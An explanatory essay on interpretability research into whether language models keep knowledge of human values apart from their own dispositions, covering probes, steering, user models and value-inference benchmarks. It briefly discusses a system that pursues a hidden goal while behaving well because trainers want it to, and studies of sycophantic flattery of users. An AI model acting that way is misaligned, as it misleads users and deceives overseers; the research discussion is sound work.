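# Whether language models represent human values separately from their own dispositions

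## What would it mean for a model to hold human values separately from its own?

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in text. Much of that text is about what people want, approve of and argue over, so a network that predicts it well must carry information about human values. The finished assistant also has tendencies of its own, such as refusing some requests, taking up some tasks more readily than others, and telling the truth or misleading in fairly consistent ways. Whether the information and the tendencies depend on the same internal mechanisms is an open question. The answer matters to anyone who wants an assistant to treat human values purely as facts about the people it serves, because such an assistant must be able to hold those facts without acting on them as its own goals.

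### Looking inside a model

For each token (a word or part of a word), a model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which carries information to the next layer. An activation contains several thousand numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line through this space, and many properties of text appear to vary, at least roughly, along one. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

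A linear probe can find such a direction. A researcher collects activations from labelled texts, for example half about speakers who value honesty and half about speakers who do not. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of the activation values that separates the two halves, and the weights are the direction. In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. Ablation removes a component of the activation, and patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

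A language model trained only on prediction can continue a text in almost anybody's voice. In a later stage called post-training, developers shape it into an assistant with a default character, usually called the Assistant. The Assistant is one persona, meaning a character the model speaks as, and a suitable prompt can still call up others. Here, "the model's own values" means the Assistant's stable tendencies to choose, refuse or favour certain things, whether or not the model experiences anything.

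*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that many probe studies between 2016 and 2019 found a wide range of information in activations, but it cautions that conclusions drawn from the presence of this information need careful thought. A probe can succeed by detecting a mere correlate of the property it is meant to find, so its success does not by itself show that the model represents that property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that relies on which word is present, since particular words mostly belong to particular categories. A probe for "this user values honesty" could likewise be detecting little more than the word "honest".

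A model may contain the right information but not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) finds that when a model had answered a question wrongly, a probe on the final layer still recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance. Probes can also miss information that affects the model's answer. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds middle-layer activations from which probes recover little about the count, although patching those activations flips the model's answer.

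Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe reads and what the model uses. They took a probe that reads truth and falsehood in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, and broke the activations into thousands of components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each activation as a sum of a few recurring parts. They then ranked the components twice, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-hundred lists shared 12 components. Removing shared components flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing components that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%. This is one probe on one small model, and when the researchers made the rankings on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.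 Removing shared components still had the larger effect, however. The same caution applies to probes for values, because a probe's direction is a hypothesis about what drives the model, and testing it requires an intervention.

### Three things called values

We first need to distinguish three things that people often conflate when they talk about "the model's grasp of human values". The first is knowledge of what people in general value, such as that most people resent a broken promise, or that observant Jews bury their dead quickly. The second is a representation of what this user wants, which the model has to infer from the conversation and which may contradict the general pattern. The third is the set of dispositions that drive the model's own choices.

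*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction that helps separate a model's own dispositions from the human values it represents. A representation is evaluative if it encodes how favourable something is to the model in its present context, and descriptive if it encodes a property of the thing itself. For example, "ice cream is good" is evaluative, while "ice cream is cold" is descriptive. "The user loves ice cream" is also descriptive, even though the user's love is itself an evaluation. To establish that a direction was evaluative, Gilg and colleagues required that it predict the model's choices between tasks, that its reading change when the model's preferences changed, and that steering along it change the model's choices.

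Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan her father's funeral according to Orthodox Jewish practice. The assistant needs to know the general rules, such as burial without delay but not on the Sabbath, a plain coffin, and no cremation. It also needs to know about this family, which might include a secular brother who wants to read a poem. It then plans the funeral around the family's wishes, and may warn the woman that a caterer she has picked is not kosher. The assistant can do all this without sharing the family's religion. If the next user wants a cremation with a jazz band, the assistant plans that with equal care and without any pull towards burial. Its knowledge of the first family's values was instrumental, because it used that knowledge to serve them without adopting their values as its own ends.

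An assistant of this kind still needs a disposition that makes it care about getting the funeral right, and if that disposition is wrong, good information about people will not correct it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on proposals to build machines that pursue human preferences and have none of their own, gives the joking example of a machine that covers the universe in paperclips, but in humanity's favourite colour. The machine uses accurate information about a human preference, but only to choose the colour while it pursues a goal that came from elsewhere.

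The dispositions that make an assistant safe need not resemble human values either. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that most of the safety comes from a motivation to reject options for rogue behaviour, applied directly to actions. This motivation can be quite unlike a human one, the paper argues, as long as it produces safe behaviour on the inputs the system actually receives. On this view, an assistant might know human morality in detail but act on much simpler motivations. Anthropic, however, wants its Claude models to have good values as well as know about them, and the constitution it wrote for them asks them to be honest and act according to good values.

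### Four tests of separation

A model might represent human values separately from its own dispositions in one sense but not in another. The weakest sense is that the two have different directions. A researcher fits one probe for what the user values and another for what the model is disposed to do, then compares their directions. A low cosine is easy to get, because two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space have a typical cosine of about 0.016. Almost any two unrelated quantities should therefore have nearly perpendicular directions, and noise in fitting the probes lowers the cosine further.

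Finding that two directions are orthogonal also doesn't show what distinguishes them. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave the open model Qwen3-32B descriptions of a series of characters. They found that the model encodes the same trait of the same character in one way on the words about that character and in a nearly unrelated way on the words about the next character (the two sets of probe weights correlated at 0.11). A researcher who found two such encodings of "values honesty", one in the user's turn and one in the assistant's, could easily mistake a difference in position for a difference in whose value is represented.

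A stronger test varies the user's values and the model's dispositions independently. The researcher sets up all four combinations of a user who does or does not value honesty and a model that is or is not disposed to it, then checks that the reading of the user's values depends only on the user and the reading of the model's disposition depends only on the model. This detects a model whose estimate of the user's values drifts towards its own. The test still covers only what an observer can read from the model.

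The test of causal roles goes further because it requires intervention. If a researcher alters the model's representation of the user's values, its predictions about the user and the help it gives should change, but its own choices should stay the same where the user's wishes are irrelevant. Altering the model's own disposition should not change how it represents the user's values. Both interventions are needed, because the result of only one may merely mean that either the representation or the disposition is harder to change than the other.

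The most demanding requirement is that a model's knowledge of human values remain distinct from its own dispositions after further training. Developers keep adjusting models after release, and training meant to change a model's behavior might also change what it knows about human values, or vice versa. Self-other overlap training even aims to reduce the difference between how a model represents itself and how it represents others.

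### A worked example

A network whose activations contain just two numbers would have two simple ways to encode "the user values honesty" and "I value honesty", where "I" is the Assistant.

In arrangement (a), the first number is for the user and the second is for the model. "The user values honesty" is (1, 0) and "I value honesty" is (0, 1). Their denials are (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The network adds the two facts when both are present, so if the user values honesty and the model does not, the result is (1, 0) + (0, −1) = (1, −1).

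In arrangement (b), the first number records whether someone values honesty (+1) or doesn't (−1), and the second records whether that someone is the user (+1) or the model (−1). "The user values honesty" is (1, 1) and "I value honesty" is (1, −1). Their denials are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

A researcher can tell the two arrangements apart by subtracting the vector for not valuing something from the vector for valuing it. In (a), this gives (2, 0) for the user and (0, 2) for the model, which are at right angles. In (b), it gives (2, 0) for both. Comparing the two positive sentences directly doesn't distinguish the arrangements, because the cosine is 0 in both. In (a) the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in (b) they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), where 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

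| What the researcher does | (a) Right angles | (b) Shared direction plus owner marker |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a probe on sentences about the user, then tries it on sentences about the model | Every sentence scores 0, so the probe is at chance | The probe works perfectly |
| Trains a probe for the owner | Succeeds only by combining the two numbers in a non-linear way | Succeeds: the second number is the owner |
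| Adds (2, 0) to "the user does not value honesty" | The sentence flips to "the user values honesty" | The sentence flips in the same way |
| Adds (2, 0) to "I do not value honesty" | The model's own number stays at −1 | The sentence flips to "I value honesty" |
| Adds (0, −2) to "the user values honesty" | The model gains a disposition against honesty, and the user's number stays at 1 | The sentence turns into "I value honesty" |

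The last row shows a risk specific to (b). Disturbing the owner marker turns a fact about the user into a fact about the model, even though the code for honesty stays the same.

Arrangement (b) also has trouble storing both facts on the same word. A user who values honesty plus a model that does not gives (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0). A user who does not plus a model that does gives (−1, 1) + (1, −1) = (0, 0), so the sum doesn't show which of them values honesty. The network can avoid this by storing the two facts on different words, and there is some evidence that models rely on doing so. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which put two relationships on a single word. Many models did poorly, with Qwen3-32B barely above chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded.

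The network can also separate the two muddled cases by adding a third number, the product of the first two multiplied by some strength k. The cases then become (0, 0, 2k) and (0, 0, −2k). The contrast for the user is now (2, 0, 2k) and the contrast for the model is (2, 0, −2k), so the cosine between them is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²). This is 1 when k = 0, which is the pure shared code, 0.6 when k = 0.5, and 0 when k = 1, where the network has in effect rebuilt arrangement (a). The two arrangements are therefore the ends of a scale, and a shared code with a partly owner-specific component would produce a middling cosine in a real model.

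### Which kind of separation an assistant needs

So far, (a) and (b) describe only how the model stores these numbers, not how it uses them. Suppose that in (a) the candour of the model's replies equals the second number plus half the first. Moving the user's number from −1 to 1 then raises the model's candour by a full point, even though the codes are at right angles. Suppose that in (b) the later layers use the honesty number as a disposition only when the owner marker is −1. Then the user's values do not affect the model's own at all, despite the wholly shared code.

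Different directions are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for instrumental knowledge, but independent variation is necessary. An assistant that could not represent a family's wish for burial without coming to favour burial itself would fail the next client. Instrumental knowledge also requires the difference in causal roles, though the user's values should still affect what the assistant does, because that is the point of knowing them. Some leakage in the (a) example could be good service, since a user who prizes honesty may want a blunter manuscript review. It would count against the assistant if the same bluntness turned up later with somebody else, when nobody had asked for it.

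One shared code for values, with a marker for whose value it is, would thus be enough for a single conversation, provided that later layers use the marker correctly. But this separation is fragile. Training that strengthened the model's own honesty by reshaping the shared direction would probably also disturb its reading of other people's honesty, and anything that corrupted the marker would make the model mix up the values it knows about with the values it acts on. A developer who plans to keep training the model and rely on the separation afterwards has reason to want more than (b).

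### What to expect before looking

Using the same representations of values for many characters is more efficient than building separate ones. Honesty is relevant to describing thousands of characters, and a network that represented it separately for each would waste capacity and couldn't apply what it learned about one character to another. The training text also favours sharing, because "I" refers to whoever is writing, so before post-training there is no particular character for whom a special representation would be useful. When post-training then singles out the Assistant, the most efficient way to represent the new character is to reuse what the network already has.

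Training on prediction also encourages a network to represent different characters' values separately. A novel may put a thief and a magistrate in the same room, and a network that blurred their values would predict both of them badly. But this requires only an owner marker, or something equivalent, that distinguishes characters in general. It gives no particular reason to separate human values from the model's own. Post-training could create that separation if developers reward answers that serve a wish the Assistant does not share, or weaken it if raters prefer an assistant that agrees with them. On these considerations alone, something near (b) is the more natural guess, and strictly perpendicular codes would need a special explanation.

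### Knowing without caring

The idea that a system might understand human values and remain indifferent to them predates today's language models. Its best-known version is a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Bensinger was answering the objection that a machine confused enough to mistake a permanent dopamine drip for human happiness would be too confused to become dangerous. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, but argued that it would gain this understanding after its goal had been set. Programmers have to choose that goal while the system is still crude and their own grasp of human values is incomplete. When the system later understands what they intended, it has no reason to replace its goal with the intended one.

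Ten years later, GPT-4 answered ethical questions sensibly and generally did what users meant, which seemed to many people to change the debate. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI had also thought it would be hard to write down an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person does, and that GPT-4 comes close to being one. A system that merely understands values may lie or stay silent, whereas one can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get a usable answer. Barnett was not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI's writers had predicted machines would fail to understand them. He also read Bensinger's essay differently from most people. On his reading, the genie cares too much about the exact objective it was given, and is indifferent only to what the programmer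 had in mind.

MIRI's side answered that the difficulty had always been getting a system to care about human values. Barnett himself quotes Nate Soares, then a leading figure at MIRI, recalling that "the hard bit is in making it care". On this view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, and getting it into the system's predictions is little reassurance. Others offered the analogy of a very short program that rings a stranger and asks what is good, which nobody thinks would solve the problem. Barnett's defenders replied that the analogy understates what a language model offers, because its judgement is available inside the system making the decision, with access to the whole context.

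The deeper disagreement is about training. Sceptics argue that an error in reasoning makes predictions worse in many fields at once, but that a bad preference, such as indifference to human welfare, makes none of them worse. Developers, however, choose what to penalise in training, and they can penalise bad conduct as directly as bad predictions. Training scores still cannot reveal a system that pursues some other goal and behaves well because it has worked out that its trainers want it to.

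A year later Barnett restated his claim more narrowly, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, and that the old fear of a machine that follows a flawed goal to the letter fits them poorly. This is hard to dispute as a description of how the models he had in mind behave, but it explains little about why they behave that way. One model might behave well because it consults an accurate representation of what people want, and another because training gave it those wants. Their answers would look alike in ordinary use, but should differ if a researcher altered each model's representation of what the user wants, because only the first model's behavior would change with it.

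## Do language models build an internal picture of their user?

A researcher can alter a model's representation of what a user wants only if the model has one. Most research so far has looked for representations of who the user is, which is a simpler question. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) established the approach for this work in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They looked inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, for a user model, which is whatever a model encodes about the person it is talking to. They then built a display that lets people see how the user model changes and correct it.

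### The dashboard study

Chen and colleagues chose four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no large collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate conversations between an assistant and a user with a given attribute, such as being male, and instructed the models to make the conversation reflect that attribute. This produced 13,900 conversations with an average of 7.5 turns. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the finished text. Its guesses matched the labels in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could rarely determine a user's education unless the user stated it.

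The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe on these conversations. For a reading probe, they added the start of a sentence in the assistant's voice, "I think the age of this user is", after the user's last message and took the activation at its final word. For a control probe, they took the activation at the end of the user's last message, with nothing added. The added words prompt the model to infer the user's age, which it might do even if it never used the age when giving advice. A control probe uses the model's state just before it writes its actual reply.

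On conversations held back from training, the reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time and the control probes 91% to 96%, but the control probes were better for steering. For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question while steering in opposite directions, for example towards an older adult and towards an adolescent, and had GPT-4 identify which answer was which. GPT-4 was correct for 93% to 100% of the questions when the directions came from control probes, and for 80% to 93% when they came from reading probes. This resembles Tiwari and colleagues' finding that what a probe relies on only partly overlaps with what a model uses.

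Some effects of steering were unwanted. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights. The altered user model had changed the assistant's factual claims, even though the existence of a direct flight does not depend on the traveller's income. A helpful assistant might well recommend a cheaper connecting flight to someone short of money, but it would not deny that direct flights exist.

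Chen and colleagues also tested the dashboard with 19 people, most of them students or researchers, who asked the model for a party outfit, a trip itinerary and an exercise plan. After six turns, the display matched what participants had reported about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The model treated one man as a woman and kept suggesting dresses. The researchers saw several such cases, in which a probe's reading was wrong about the person but matched the model's behaviour. These cases are anecdotes, but they are more direct evidence of a user model than the accuracy figures, because if the probe were detecting something the model ignores, it would be hard to explain why the probe's mistakes matched mistakes in the advice.

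### What the words alone give away

The accuracy figures are now much weaker evidence than they once were. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the same synthetic conversations without a language model, using only which words, pairs of words and short strings of letters occur in the text. Garg calls the score of such a classifier the floor, because a probe has to beat it before its success is evidence of what the model adds to the text.

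| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Words only | Words only, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the floor, and every control probe scores below the floor. The classifier does about as well when given only the user's side of the conversation, so the clues are in what the role-played user writes. For example, a role-played teenager who mentions homework and a curfew tells any reader roughly how old he is. The model's activations must carry some trace of those words for it to reply to them. A probe that picks up this trace will score 0.98 whether or not the model has combined the clues into an estimate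 of the user's age.

A model with an excellent picture of its user would also score no better than 0.98 on this material, because the floor is already within a few hundredths of a perfect score. To measure how much of that gap a probe closes, Garg subtracts the floor from the probe's score and divides by the gap. This gives 0.27 for gender and −0.24 for education, but because the gap is so small, a tiny change in the probe's score or the floor would change these results a lot. Garg therefore concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish a user model nor rule one out. Settling the question requires conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

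The words-only classifier was trained on conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote and loses accuracy on ones that Llama-2-Chat wrote (last column of the table), so part of what it learned was how GPT-3.5 plays a woman or a pensioner. A harder test for a probe would be to keep its accuracy across the same change, and passing it would be better evidence. Probes for other properties have passed similar tests. Garg cites a truth probe that other researchers trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, where it reached 0.97 while the words alone gave 0.49, which is chance.

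Garg's objection does not apply to steering, because adding a direction that the model ignores would not change its answers. Chen and colleagues' control directions changed nearly all of them, so the model does use whatever those directions track. It is less clear that they track the user. GPT-4 judged only which of two answers suited an older person and which an adolescent, and a direction that made any text sound elderly would also pass that test. To show that a direction concerns the user in particular, a researcher would have to steer towards an older user and find that the model's advice changes but the ages of characters in its stories and its descriptions of itself do not. Such a result would be possible if models have separate codes for the present speaker and the other speaker.

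### Assumptions from miso soup and beer

The experiment in *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) comes closer to the test Garg asks for, though it predates his paper. The researchers tested whether models infer who someone is from stereotyped interests, which they called implicit personalisation, and whether the inference survives when the person says otherwise. They built 14,000 conversations from templates instead of asking a model to invent users. In each, a simulated user opens with a greeting that may state an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old"), then asks about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. These are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

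The researchers trained their probes only on the greetings, with a class for "no information", and then applied the probes later in the conversation, after the user had talked about soup or beer. A classifier trained only on the words of those greetings would have had almost no basis for a prediction, since the greetings do not mention soup. When a probe outputs "Asian" after a conversation about miso soup, the association must therefore come from the model.

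The three models tested inferred identity from stereotypes to very different degrees. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe read "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with the matching stereotypes and in 7.4% of those without any. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Stating the user's identity at the start helped but did not always override the stereotypes. For several groups in Gemma, including white and non-binary users, the probe favoured the stereotyped group (56% to 74% of readings) over the one the user had named (24% to 39%). Stated identities persisted better in Llama, though its probe still gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations with conflicting stereotypes. The readings are noisy, however. Even in neutral conversations, the age probes for Gemma and Llama tended towards "child" in later rounds, which suggests that probes trained on greetings do not transfer perfectly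 to the rest of a conversation.

Asking a model what it assumes about a user is a poor way to find out which assumptions it will act on. When users asked directly, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But the models did use the stereotype when race was merely relevant to a request. For example, after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, the user asked for a story about themselves at a festival of "my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

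Steering the activations towards the identity that the user had stated largely undid the effect of the stereotypes, and the stated group became the model's most probable completion in more than 77% of conversations. Steering them towards "no information" made the answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often than before. The probe could recognise a greeting that revealed nothing about the user, but steering along its direction did not make the model treat the user as unknown.

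### Real conversations give away much less

People do not usually speak in stereotypes for six rounds of a conversation. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses two large collections of real conversations with language models, along with participants' own descriptions of who they were. One collection, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other has 26,521 with people in India and the United States.

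The probes did poorly on this material. The researchers scored them with macro F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and false identifications and counts every group equally. The best probes scored about 40 when choosing among all the groups for an attribute, and about 70 when choosing between two groups of equal size. The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to classify the users in PRISM. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. On education it did no better than random guessing.

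Neither these low scores nor the earlier high ones prove whether models have a user model. Chen and colleagues' role-played users revealed so much that the text alone was enough to infer their traits, while a real person asking about a travel budget may reveal so little that nobody could guess her education. We don't know how well the best possible reader would do on these conversations. But given the low scores, the earlier figures of 94% and above are weak evidence of what happens when ordinary people talk to a chatbot.

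In the same study, researchers tested whether demographics affect the advice people receive. They added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation and compared the answers. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $342. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation explained far more of this variation than demographics did. For Gemma 3 12B, salary recommendations for two users who had discussed the same topic differed on average by $1,483 if they belonged to the same group and by $1,508 if they did not. For users who had discussed different topics, the figures were $1,677 and $1,681. In some models, discussing luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and discussing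 budgets or a job search lowered it.

A model may treat two people differently without having inferred the age, gender or ethnicity of either. It may still be using some picture of the user. Someone who has been planning a luxury holiday has revealed something about her means and tastes, and a model might recommend a higher salary because it has registered that. Neither collection records income, and Neplenbroek and colleagues did not set out to separate an inference about the user's tastes from a simple carry-over of expensive-sounding words. Their results are evidence against the idea that demographic categories are the main thing a model takes from a conversation.

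### What the user wants

Demographics are the wrong thing to infer when the aim is to serve someone's wishes. If a model inferred that the woman planning her father's funeral is fifty and Jewish, it still could not deduce that her brother wants to read a poem. A guess based on a stereotype can also override something the user has said, as the miso soup experiment showed.

There is little research on how language models represent what their users want. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, note that earlier work on what models infer about users dealt almost entirely with demographics. A handful of studies from 2026, including theirs, look instead at what a user wants from the next reply or plans to do with it. There still seem to be no probes for a particular user's lasting values, such as whether she puts honesty before tact.

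Cheng and colleagues tried to explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and tell them they did nothing wrong. They asked models to score each user from 0 to 1 on nine statements, such as "the user is seeking validation" or "the user is right". They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the models' activations and used the probes to steer the models. Steering mostly changed how sycophantic the replies were in the direction the researchers had predicted, but steering towards a user who seeks objectivity had the opposite of the expected effect. In a separate survey, people said they expected objective information more often when asking an AI a question than when asking another person the same question. On this account, some flattery comes from a wrong estimate of what the user wants, and a developer could reduce it by correcting the estimate without changing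 the model's own dispositions.

The link between a model's estimate of its user and its reply is looser than this suggests. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the elicitation on 300 requests for advice, using one original model and four variants of it. In the original, the correlation between the assumptions the model stated and how far its reply validated the user was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Three of the variants also showed some link. The fourth, an "antisocial" variant, showed none, and the best predictor of a validating reply was a stated belief that the user was right. Two models might therefore form similar estimates of what a user wants and still respond differently. The problem Garg raised also applies here, because a message full of distress could by itself lead a model both to report that the user wants comfort and to give comfort, so the steering results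 are again better evidence.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) starts from the point, illustrated by the man with the dresses, that a model can act on its picture of the user even when that picture is wrong. Its method isolates a user state in the model's activations that researchers can change directly. When they changed the intent that the model attributed to the user but kept the request the same, the model's tendency to refuse changed. A good assistant should behave this way, since a locksmith and a burglar may ask the same question. But this means that a change in refusals is not enough to show that a researcher has altered the model's own values, because the researcher may have altered only its view of the user.

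*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) is the most careful attempt to find a user's wish in a model's activations and compare the result with what the words alone reveal. In the experiment, a user shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The final message is identical in both cases, and only an earlier sentence differs ("I'm proud of this one" or "Be blunt"). Kwon wrote eight versions of each sentence, trained a probe on the model's activations for seven pairs, and tested it on the eighth. A words-only classifier scored 0.48, no better than chance. The probe scored 0.74 at layer 6 of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and 1.00 at layer 24. It also reached 1.00 in five other models of up to 14 billion parameters.

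In a harder version, the sender didn't state the wish and mentioned only that the birdhouse was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. The probes scored between 0.87 and 0.95 in the six models, against 0.65 for a classifier that used only the words. This gap is smaller than before, but the demographic probes showed no such gap. The words-only classifier is a weak baseline, though, because it can't link related words such as "blunt" and "harsh", and a probe could beat it by detecting that the earlier sentence was about criticism in general. Kwon tried to rule out one such shortcut, the warmth of the message. A probe trained on warm messages still worked on neutral ones, with an accuracy of 0.63 to 0.83 depending on the model.

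The models did not always act on what a user wanted, even when the probe could detect it. Qwen2.5-3B left out unwanted feedback for only 65% of the people who wanted recognition. Steering raised this to 98%, but asking the model to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it from 65% to 45%. Two of the other models showed a similar gap and improved similarly with steering, while the remaining three mostly gave people what they wanted without it. A model can evidently represent what someone wants without acting on it, and here the failure looks more like a tendency to offer advice than a lack of information.

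Kwon's steering results need more caution than his probe results. When he applied the same steering to people who had asked for blunt criticism, the two small Qwen models nearly stopped giving it, with feedback falling from 77% to 7% of replies in one and from 80% to 12% in the other. He takes this to mean that the steered wish overrode the explicit request, and points out that the direction is almost at right angles to one fitted to feedback itself. But that is weak evidence that the two directions do different things, so the steering may have changed the model's estimate of the user, or it may partly have just suppressed criticism. The learned direction also had only slightly more effect than the most effective of 48 random directions. Steering one way and then the other changed the number of replies with feedback by 14 out of 24 in one model and 16 in another, compared with 13 and 15 for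 the random directions. For a second pair of wishes, to be heard or to be helped, the probe again identified the wish better than the words did (0.71 to 0.86 against 0.57), but random directions steered the replies about as well as the learned one.

A wish for praise on one occasion is not yet a value. The person with the birdhouse may want harsh criticism of her novel the next day, and both wishes could follow from a settled view about when candour is worth the hurt. To find a representation of that view, a researcher would need several conversations in which the same person discusses unrelated topics without stating the view outright. A words-only baseline would also have to score as low as Kwon's. Without such a probe, the evidence on how well models grasp an individual's values comes mainly from behavioural tests, in which a model sees some of a person's choices and predicts others.

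## Can models tell what a person values from what they would choose themselves?

A model that correctly predicts someone's next choice may have inferred her values, or it may have relied on a superficial feature her earlier choices shared. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test in which these two explanations lead to different predictions.

### When values and style come apart

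Suppose a user chooses between two AI tools. One takes care not to harm anyone and writes formally, while the other puts fairness first and writes casually. She picks the first, and does the same in many similar choices. She may care about avoiding harm, or she may just like formal prose. The model then gets a new pair, in which the careful tool writes casually and the fair one writes formally, and has to predict which she will choose. If it predicts the careful tool, it has followed the value rather than the style.

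Ashkinaze and colleagues used eleven values, including justice, tradition and avoiding harm, and twenty preferences that people had rated as shallow, such as wanting frequent or minimal feedback. They set the choices in fields such as healthcare, law and finance, and showed the models up to 40 choices before each prediction. Across nine models from Google, Meta and OpenAI and about 105,000 predictions, the predictions followed the value at an average rate of 0.30, where guessing would give 0.50. The rates ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples did not help, and larger models did slightly worse overall.

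Models did much better when the researchers named the values. In one check, the researchers told them that a user ranked one value above another and asked which of two unlabelled options she would choose. The models picked the option that matched her higher-ranked value 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. In another check, the researchers described the combination of value and style behind each option, and the models matched descriptions to options 99% of the time. These checks show that models know what these values mean and can use a named value to predict a choice, although neither check set value against style.

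The models mostly failed to infer the value from the choices. Telling them to go by the user's underlying values whenever these conflicted with shallow preferences raised the rate only to 0.33. The increase should have been much larger if the models had already identified the value and merely considered style the better guide. Asking for a short rationale before each answer lowered the rate to 0.25, and the rationales often mentioned surface features.

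The score of 0.30 is hard to interpret because the examples fit both explanations equally well. A person who always picks the tool with frequent feedback may simply want frequent feedback, and a model that predicts this has made no logical mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. Their three experiments with people tested the materials, not the main task, so there is no human rate to compare with the models'. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. A cautious reading is that the models defaulted to the surface explanation, although they could use the value once somebody named it.

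Each value was preferred in some trials and rejected in others, so a model that always predicted its own favourite would have scored near 0.50. The low average therefore doesn't show that the models mistook their own values for the user's. The models did best on tradition (0.51), and they were more likely to follow a value if they had rated it unpopular.

In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred users' personality traits from their stated preferences, and its errors ran in one direction. It identified every high score, such as strong openness to new experience, but at most 40% of the low ones, such as a liking for routine. Its accuracy recovered when it judged abstract answers to questions instead of a user directly. *PACIFIC* attributes the difference to training on human approval, which may lead a model to treat a low score as a criticism. If so, the model could recognise low scores but tended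 not to assign them to a person.

### A month of conversation

An assistant usually has to infer values from ordinary conversation. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. For about a month, the participants chatted with "Day", a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. It was instructed to talk like a good friend, and its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each. They also completed a standard 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, and then judged an AI's interpretation of their chats in a long interview.

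The researchers studied three abilities. One was extraction, in which the system drew a map of the topics each person had discussed and the feelings they had expressed about them. Participants gave it 3.95 out of 5 for representing their values accurately.

For embodiment, it answered five questions in the participant's voice, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Participants rated four unlabelled answers to each question from 0% to 100% on how closely they resembled the participant's own views and voice. Answers based on the chats averaged 77%, those based on the questionnaire 73%, those based on random values 51%, and those written to be the person's opposite 35%. The answers based on random values scored as high as they did partly because they were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone.

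For explanation, the system filled in the questionnaire on each participant's behalf and gave its reasons. It matched the participant's own answer exactly on 30% of comparisons and came within one point, on a six-point scale, on 64%. For whole values, the rank correlation between its scores and participants' own was about 0.58. This is a moderate result, and some of it may come from knowing what young people generally value. A researcher could measure how much came from knowledge of the individual by testing how well the average participant's profile predicts each person's answers.

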